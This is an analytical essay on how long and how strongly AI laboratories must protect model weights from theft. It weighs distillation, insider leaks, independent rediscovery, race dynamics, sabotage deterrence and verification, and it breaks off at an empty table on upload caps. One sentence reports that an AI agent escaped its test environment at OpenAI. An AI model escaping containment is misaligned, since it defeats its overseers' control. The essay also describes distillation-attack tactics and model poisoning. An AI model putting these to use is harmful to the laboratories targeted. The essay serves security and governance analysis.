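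Before the theft, DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain. The theft closes that gap at once, but it starts to widen again because DeepCent works at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. These figures are fairly consistent. A rival that drew level in February and then worked at half pace would be three months behind by August, and the leaked research secrets that DeepCent also receives in the story could explain the smaller gap.

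The scenario's assumption of 50 per cent for early 2026, or 1.5 times, is close to the estimate of 1.6 times for better methods based on Anthropic's code output. But the scenario also assumed China would have about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, more than twice the share that Epoch AI found Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The two figures may count slightly different chips. If the lower figure is more accurate, a real DeepCent would gain less from a stolen model than the fictional one does.

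In AI 2027, China steals only one model. The scenario assumes that OpenBrain could make a second theft much harder at little cost, mainly by closing fast internet connections out of its data centres, so that copying the next model would take more than three months. It also assumes that a rival only two or three months behind would gain too little from a second theft to justify the greater effort. The first assumption could fail if models become smaller or thieves learn to compress them better, because upload limits work best against very large files.

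The second reason follows from the rule that a theft can't bring a rival forward by more than the time it is behind. By August 2027, however, the scenario's models multiply the pace of research on methods by 25 in the United States and by 10 in China. If China stole the better model two months before it could build an equal one, and had the chips to use it fully, it would gain (25 − 10) × 2, or 30 research-months. A great deal happens in the scenario in that time, even though it would put China only 1.2 calendar months further ahead.

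## Can rivals catch up without stealing weights?

Chinese developers have come within about four to eight months of the best released models, and none is publicly known to have stolen weights to do it. A rival can train on a model's answers, hire the people who built it, bug their meeting rooms, read published research or work out the same methods itself. If these approaches give the rival the same abilities almost as soon as theft would, a laboratory that spends heavily on guarding its weights gains only a few weeks.

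These routes shorten the exclusive period by reducing either the public lag (L) or the time a rival needs to build an equal model (R). The strength of the objection depends on how large those reductions are and whether the routes work against a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to write them. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

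loss = −[log S(y₁) + log S(y₂) + … + log S(yₙ)]

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer and S is the probability the student gives each one after the prompt and the tokens before it. The student gets worked examples of things that the teacher's developer had to find out by expensive trial and error.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

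Someone with the teacher's weights can train a student more effectively than a customer can. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60 per cent chance of coming next, another 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent. A customer sees only the word it picked, but someone running the model can see all the probabilities and train the student to match them, so each prompt yields much more information. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that distillation in the strict sense needs this sort of access.

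### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
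| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude an answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there. The replies could serve as training examples of reasoning.

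Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded by publication. American agencies later made a similar accusation, that six Chinese firms had carried out large-scale distillation from several American models.

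### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no estimate. scaling01 thinks that distillation explains some of the progress and that its extent is unknown.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good a lab's models are. MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, yet DeepSeek still released one of the leading open-weight models that spring. DeepSeek may have used its exchanges better, perhaps by having Claude grade answers. Or Anthropic may have missed most of DeepSeek's exchanges, or DeepSeek may have needed little help.

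The timing of Chinese developers' gains is also inconclusive. Their scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American developers' between August and October 2025, even though they have fewer chips. That could mark the start of large-scale distillation, but scaling01 doesn't put much weight on it. Catching up is easier when someone else has shown which direction works, and developers can train towards well-known public tests. The comparison also covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese developers.

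Kimi K3's uneven skills are consistent both with Moonshot learning from Claude and with it catching up through its own work. scaling01 put the model about a month and a half behind American models on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agents and short coding problems, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. It was among the best models at writing fast code for AI chips, but it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Moonshot allegedly sought agent and coding skills from Claude, but customers also pay for those skills, so Moonshot had good reason to concentrate on them anyway.

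So distillation probably shortens the public lag, by an amount that nobody outside these companies can state with any confidence.

### A model with no outside users

Distillation requires the teacher model's answers, so it can start almost as soon as a model is public, but not much earlier. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillation therefore shortens L but doesn't change the release delay D.

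Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open developers need another six months to match it, or three with heavy distillation. Distillation then cuts the lead over open developers that a thief gains by stealing the weights on the first day from twelve months to nine. It cannot shorten the first six months, when the model is still unreleased.

If a laboratory never releases a model, a rival must steal it or build an equal one. Laboratories that hold back their best models, as Anthropic began to do in November, close the easiest route to their abilities. This also makes theft relatively more attractive, since a rival that could once have bought the model's answers through a reseller now has to break in to get them.

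Withholding a model may not fully prevent rivals from distilling it, because laboratories distill their own models too. scaling01 thinks Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, anyone who distills Fable 5 indirectly gets some of Mythos Preview's abilities. Limited releases also create a risk, since anyone who can query a model can save its answers. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April could have done this. However, a useful collection might take many thousands of exchanges, which would be easier to notice among a few partners than among millions of customers.

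### Secrets that fit on a page

Algorithmic secrets can leak before a model has a single outside user, and they are tiny. In a forecast of AI security, Dean treats the most important new research information at a leading laboratory as about 10 kilobytes of text a month, or roughly 1,700 words. He counts the loss of more than one kilobyte as a failure of security, and compares that with a weights file of 2 terabytes. (He writes that the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures give two billion.)

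Upload limits would slow the theft of weights, but they are useless against a leak as small as Dean's kilobyte. A limit strict enough to make a 2-terabyte theft take three months would still let through about 250 kilobytes a second, so the kilobyte would be out in 4 milliseconds.

His figure of one kilobyte is an assumption, and probably too small for a full recipe, which also involves code, data and many settings. But an expert may not need all of it. Learning in a single sentence that one approach works at large scale and that another failed after three months of trying could save a rival a good deal of computing.

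Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 people at a leading American company had fairly broad access to such information and could probably reproduce it from memory, and he expected about 2,000 in 2026. Taking the Manhattan Project as a rough guide, he assumed that 0.5 to 1 per cent of staff would be passing secrets to the other side, or 10 to 20 people out of 2,000. These are guesses, but the number of people matters more than the precise rate. At 0.5 per cent, even a group of 200 would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such person.

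Most knowledge probably moves between rivals without spying. California, where the leading laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs can't lawfully take confidential documents, but they remember which experiments failed. Job changes are likely to spread methods among American companies faster than to China.

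### Two insider cases

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), they said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, the links between them and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models.

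In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

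A court found that Ding, an insider, stole AI secrets for his own ventures, but not that he spied for China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is not very reassuring, because Ding still kept copying files for a year, and a trained spy would presumably be more careful. The case is weaker evidence of what such secrets are worth, because prosecutors described plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform, not a finished platform.

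The allegations in the OpenAI case are not yet proven in court. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors allege that cameras showed an engineer near the room, which he had no authority to enter, on several dates. They also allege that on October 5 he appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere.

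Authorities arrested the OpenAI employee on October 9. Officials say he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage or trade-secret theft. He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

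Whoever planted the recorder didn't need the weights to learn something valuable. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text. Most of it would be worthless to a rival, but Dean's 10 kilobytes a month could easily come up in a few meetings.

### Are methods worth more than weights?

Methods now seem to matter more than the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish also credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

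Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of that difference came from the later stage, reinforcement learning. A thief who took only an early checkpoint of 3.7 Sonnet would have missed most of the improvement unless they also knew how to do the later training.

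*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took six units of compute to train a year ago would take one today. If the rate holds, a rival that obtains methods m months ahead of its own gains as much as it would from multiplying its training compute by 6^(m/12).

| Head start in methods | Equivalent increase in training compute |
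|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 6 times |

This matters more because training runs are smaller than many outsiders had thought. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40 per cent of their maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations in about four months. Chinese companies own the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, so a well-funded Chinese developer could afford such a run if it knew how to do it.

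backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this weakens plans to limit the spread of AI by monitoring large stocks of chips. A reply to the post makes a fair objection. Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more, and the reply suggests 3 × 10^26 operations as a possible figure for Fable 5. On the same assumptions, that would take 75,000 chips for four months, which is still less than a tenth of China's stock.

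The table probably overstates what a rival short of chips would gain. Many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which one method improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and four times in a run 100,000 times as large. A rival limited to small runs would get little from such a secret. But small tests also wouldn't show that the method was worth using, so a tip about what works at scale could be very valuable to a developer with enough compute for one large run but not for many failed ones.

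A rival that steals research secrets needs chips to find the next method. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. If training runs differed in size by that much, a rival with methods six months old would be behind by a factor of about 22 in effective training compute (9 from computing power × 2.4 from methods). If it stole every method, it would still be behind by a factor of nine.

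For a rival that trains its own frontier models, stolen methods still seem more useful than stolen weights. Under the moderate assumptions used earlier, stealing an internal model on the first day of three months' internal use advances the rival's research by about two months. If the rival's methods are six months behind, stealing enough secrets to close a third of that gap would help about as much, and the rival could use those secrets in every later model.

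### Finding the same methods independently

A rival may also catch up on its own, often because it knows that something can be done. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, with a paper describing a training method that other developers could start from.

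DeepSeek isn't a clear example of independent rediscovery, since OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Rediscovery can also take longer. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from the same kind of training, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit, despite being rich and based in the same city as OpenAI.

Leading laboratories now publish fewer of their methods than DeepSeek did, and they disagree about what is safe to reveal. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. He acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Competitors can learn from a score that an improvement is possible without learning how to make it. Anthropic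 was more cautious when it redacted METR's assessment.

In July, scaling01 estimated when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The estimate was late December 2026 based on Moonshot's own trend and March 2027 based on the trend for all Chinese models, about ten and twelve months after Anthropic's staff began to use the model. On the Artificial Analysis index, where Chinese models tend to do better, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in a little over eight months. So R was probably between eight and twelve months for a leading Chinese developer in this case. It would be longer without whatever help distillation has given.

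### Which leaks make stolen weights more useful?

Some leaks replace stolen weights and others add to them. Suppose a rival has a stolen internal model to itself for seven months and gains half a research-month for each month of use. If it needs six weeks to get the model running well, it has 5.5 useful months.

| What else the rival obtains | Useful months | Research-months gained from the weights |
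|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| The laboratory's software for running the model, which saves the six weeks | 7 | 3.5 |
| Training methods that let it build an equal model in four months | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

Software and infrastructure of the kind Ding took can therefore make stolen weights more valuable. But training methods, independent discovery and published research mostly replace stolen weights, because they shorten the time a rival needs to build an equal model itself.

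Distillation can make stolen weights less useful or more useful. Distilling a public product helps open models catch up, so the stolen weights go out of date sooner. But a rival short of chips could also distil the stolen model itself, which would make the theft more useful to it. A developer that has already practised distillation on Claude through thousands of accounts would know how to do this, and with its own copy of the model it would have no accounts that could be banned.

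The objection that rivals can catch up without stealing weights is therefore fairly strong for released models, because rivals can train on their answers from the day of release. It is much weaker for a model used only inside a laboratory, since rivals can barely distill such a model and rediscovery seems to take most of a year. Only leaked methods could make guarding its weights pointless, and only against rivals that can train at that scale, since a group that can't, such as a criminal one, would still need the weights.

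## Could stronger protection make the race more dangerous?

Better security for unreleased models could make AI development more dangerous even when it works, if its side effects are strong enough. A laboratory has more to gain from being first if nobody can steal its lead, and a government that can't find out what the laboratory has may assume the worst. A hidden lead could also give one company or state far more power than anyone else.

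### A lead that lasts is worth more

Suppose two countries are racing to build a very capable model. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner won't be alone for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less of a disaster. Let W be the value to a country of having the model alone, L the value when only its rival has it, and T the value when both do. If the loser steals the model with probability s, winning is better than losing by

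[(1 − s)W + sT] − [(1 − s)L + sT] = (1 − s)(W − L)

Security that cut the chance of theft from 80 per cent to 20 per cent would therefore make winning four times as important.

That calculation assumes a theft makes the two countries equal, which it wouldn't today. Under the moderate assumptions used earlier, a rival that stole an internal model seven months before it could otherwise get an equal one would advance its research by about two months. If theft removes only 30 per cent of the winner's advantage, (1 − s) becomes (1 − 0.3s), and the same improvement in security makes winning only about a quarter more important. If internal models made research five times as fast, theft would remove about three quarters of the advantage, and winning would become slightly more than twice as important. The argument is fairly weak for now but will get stronger if AI takes over more of the research.

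Laboratories also might not respond much to the larger reward. They already compete hard for customers and investors, even though a capable state could probably defeat their security. A foreign state would struggle to sell a stolen model to those customers, so the risk of theft barely reduces the commercial reward for being first. Governments are more likely to respond, because they care more about what their rivals have.

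### Rivals that cannot see inside

One participant in an online discussion of AI security argued that a race gets worse when a country fears its rival has a decisive model but can't steal the model to check. On this view, it would be best if the major powers could all access each other's models.

The argument rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are equally strong, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each builds more weapons to be safe. Each then sees the other building and builds even more. If each could count the other's warheads, both could see that they were equal and stop.

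Stealing a rival's AI model reveals what the rival has, as counting its warheads does, but the thief also gets the model and can use it to build a better one. Owning warheads hardly helps a country make more, and a country with several thousand gains almost nothing from additional ones, whatever its rival has. A country that stole a research model and left it unused might fall behind a rival that used its own, so knowing what the rival has wouldn't make it safe to stop racing.

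The same participant replied that chips will probably matter more than weights, which would make the situation more like the nuclear one. That is a fair point while China has so few of the world's AI chips. If chips do matter more, stealing the weights would also reassure a rival less, because the rival would learn what one copy of the model can do but not how many copies the leader is running.

Theft also reassures only the thief, because a laboratory that discovers a theft doesn't know how fast the thief is now working and so has a new reason to hurry. In the two-step race described earlier, this uncertainty put a careful leader at risk of losing.

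A rival can learn a lot without the weights, since test results and plans can leak as easily as research secrets. A laboratory can also guard a model closely while telling others that it exists and what it can do. The danger of rivals not knowing what each other's models can do is therefore mainly an argument against secrecy, and only partly against protecting weights.

### Concentrated power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which one state uses AI to upend the nuclear balance and gain complete control over its rivals. That state might, for example, find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build missile defences that could stop any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

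A company, or a small group within a government, might gain similar power over its own country. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing concentrated power as one benefit of commercial competition. Strong security removes one way for competitors to catch up, though it doesn't prevent competition.

How much this matters depends on which disaster seems more likely. If advanced AI is easy to control, the main danger is that someone uses it to seize power, and several projects at a similar level are a useful check on that. If it is hard to control, each additional project is another chance for something to go wrong, and close competition leaves everyone less time to prevent it.

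Theft is a poor remedy even for someone who mainly fears a seizure of power. The most likely thief of a well-guarded model is a foreign intelligence agency, which would keep the copy for its own government. The courts, legislators and employees who might restrain a company at home would gain nothing from the theft. They need to know what the model can do and how the company is using it, and outside evaluators can tell them without anyone copying the weights.

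### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. A state has reason to fear a rival's project because the rival could use a very powerful system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger them. The state could respond with covert operations that spoil a training run or, in the extreme, with attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

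Such thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, so these cases are better evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out.

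*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might deter states from provocative projects. The paper also cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences because they might undermine nuclear deterrence. The same reasoning could apply to security at an AI laboratory. If isolation made a project immune to cyberattack, a frightened rival might have to choose between bombing the data centre and doing nothing.

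But protections against theft only partly protect against sabotage. Upload limits, for example, do little to stop an intruder who wants to corrupt something inside. A laboratory could in principle make theft very difficult while remaining open to sabotage, but criminals and reckless insiders could then exploit that weakness as well as cautious governments.

MAIM is compatible with strong protection of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong information security to keep weights away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they want states to give one another some view into their data centres. They also recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and building data centres far from cities. The serious risk is a project that rivals can't see into or quietly disrupt, while they believe a few months' lead could decide everything. The research speed-ups measured in 2026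 are too small to justify that belief, but a frightened government may act before it has good measurements.

### When strong security arrives

Another participant in the online discussion replied that governments will eventually insist on strong security, so the choice is about when it arrives. Suppose a laboratory with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it at once. The American government then imposes strong security on the laboratory. The next models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster, so to stay ahead the United States rushes to build systems far more capable than people. Meanwhile, China can no longer see what the laboratory is doing.

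This may be the worst order of events, because the rival gets a powerful model and then can no longer see what is developed next. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

The argument is weaker if strong security never arrives. The participant who favoured mutual access thought that keeping weights from a capable state would be unprecedented, at least for systems connected to the internet or used by thousands of people. If nobody manages it, China could steal the later models too, and this particular race would not start.

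Someone could also argue that neglecting security now will slow the race later, because laboratories will have to stop to install it. One reply is that this pause might well not happen, and would probably come at the wrong time if it did. Spare months would be more useful once AI can help a great deal with safety research.

### Anthropic's slowdown

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), according to an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)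 reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

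The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model of how AI progress might accelerate. Two analyses use it to estimate the effects of these measures: Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The longer waits in the table are part of a law Amodei has proposed. All the estimates for waits assume that the waits continue as AI progress accelerates.

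| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
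| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work | Lifland |

The training delay has such a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, but the effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous one, which is only a little worse. These results are medians from one group's model, and their ranges are very wide, so the comparison between measures is more useful than the exact number of days.

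Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

### Does a protected lead pay for caution?

Anthropic's delay fits poorly with the claim that laboratories will use a protected lead to work on safety. The company slowed down because its security was not yet good enough for the next model, so a lack of protection caused the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested an explanation more favorable to the claim, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, so they worried less about Chinese developers catching up and felt able to slow down. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the timing.

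The small size of the lead is a bigger difficulty. In the announcement, Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. Protecting weights from China doesn't slow an American competitor that is three months behind. A careful laboratory could therefore have perfect security and still feel it had no time to spare.

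Even the lead over China may be too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. By his figures, that much extra time would use up the whole American lead and probably more. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would want the United States to continue as slowly as it could without losing. A protected lead would help with that fallback and might help start the negotiations, but it couldn't replace an agreement.

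Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up, though he thinks a leader can do more to spread good safety practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Secrecy might reduce this effect a little, since a competitor can't chase a model it doesn't know about. But in 2026 the laboratories announced results from models they were not yet selling.

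Slowing down makes protection more valuable. A pause in releases lengthens the exclusive period, and a waiting period before internal use delays the laboratory but not a thief. Under a 60-to-90-day wait, someone who copied a model on its first day could do research with it for two or three months before its owner could. At the speed difference assumed earlier, half a research-month per month, the thief would gain 1 to 1.5 research-months. A laboratory that expected such thefts would be reluctant to wait.

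### OpenAI's proposed limits

Laboratories that fear falling behind if they slow down alone could agree to slow down together. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow progress deliberately.

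On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. It argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

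The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes recent models capable. The Claude Sonnet models compared in the previous section were nearly equal at predicting text and differed mainly because of later reinforcement learning. A laboratory could comply with the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable.

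The proposal also leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI suggests the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But monitoring would have to cover unreleased models, and a company could report an older model's score instead.

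### Reassuring a rival without giving it the weights

The simplest way to reassure a rival would be to let it send questions to the model. But the rival couldn't be sure it was using the laboratory's best model, or that the laboratory hadn't deliberately weakened it. Extensive access would also let the rival distill the model. Running a fixed set of tests and sharing only the scores would reveal much less.

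*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments could run such tests. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The sealed area could also confirm that the weights being tested are the ones the laboratory uses in its daily work. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

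Even a perfect test of one model can't prove there isn't a better one elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Each data centre would keep a record of its work, and inspectors would repeat a sample of that work in a facility both sides trusted. If the record covered nearly all of the chips' time, too little would remain for a large secret training run.

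Inspectors would have little margin for error. A developer could train most of 2026's Claude models in about four months with 25,000 chips, which is only 2.5 per cent of what Chinese companies own. Inspectors who accounted for 97 per cent of China's chips could therefore still miss such a run. Scher and Thiergart add that developers could spread a run over several smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

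Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but most of the technical methods need years of development. As a quicker step, Amodei's September essay proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this. The evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down, which readers of Amodei's November announcement had no way to do. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and moved on to the next stage of their training. But a Chinese official might not trust an American evaluator, particularly after Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

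Strong security would make such agreements easier to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely, so that inspectors can see everything the model is used for. A single stolen copy would defeat the monitoring, because the thief could run it anywhere. They therefore list protection against theft among the measures that governments need to start early.

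## How strong must protection be, and for how long?

A laboratory has to keep a model's weights secret until the people who might steal them could get an equal model some other way, which took a little over eight months for Claude Mythos Preview. Protection also has to start during training, so any single model may need it for a year or so. The laboratory needs protection all the time, because it will have a better model by the time the old one stops being worth guarding.

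### When protection starts and ends

A late checkpoint can be nearly as useful as the finished model. If C is the time from the first checkpoint worth stealing to the first internal use, and E is the exclusive period counted from that first use, the laboratory has to protect the weights for

P = C + E

Anthropic hasn't said when Mythos Preview's checkpoints became valuable. If they became valuable two months before staff began using the model, P was about 313 days (60 + 253), or just over ten months. C also depends on the thief, because an early checkpoint is much more useful to a rival laboratory that can do the later training itself than to a criminal group.

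Anthropic's decision to improve its security before pretraining its next model follows this logic. If the company trained the model first, the checkpoints would be exposed for months.

Protection against misuse can end once an open-weight model matches the protected model in the dangerous skill, which may happen later than it does for general ability. A few models are still worth protecting after that, such as one trained on the laboratory's internal documents.

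Protection that only delays a theft can also be useful. Under the moderate assumptions used earlier, a rival loses half a research-month for every month of delay.

A laboratory has to withstand long attacks even when the exclusive period is short. An operation in RAND's OC4 class lasts about a year and one in OC5 lasts several, which is longer than most models stay ahead. A state that began planning when it heard about a model would usually be too late, so it would do better to get into the laboratory first and wait for a model worth taking. If a laboratory tightens security only after a model has proved dangerous, an intruder may already be inside.

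### Slowing down the copy

The weights file is so large that a laboratory can make copying it slow. If the file contains S bytes and a data centre lets out at most b bytes a second, copying takes S ÷ b seconds. To move a 10-terabyte file in 90 days, a thief needs

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.3 million bytes a second

or 1.3 megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a slow home internet connection. A lower cap makes the theft take longer than three months. The table compares several caps with a four-month public lag, for a thief who starts on the day of release, and with the 253 days for Mythos Preview, for a thief who starts on the first day of internal use. It assumes that part of the file is of little use.

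| Cap on outgoing data | Days to copy 10 terabytes | Days left of a four-month lag | Days left of 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
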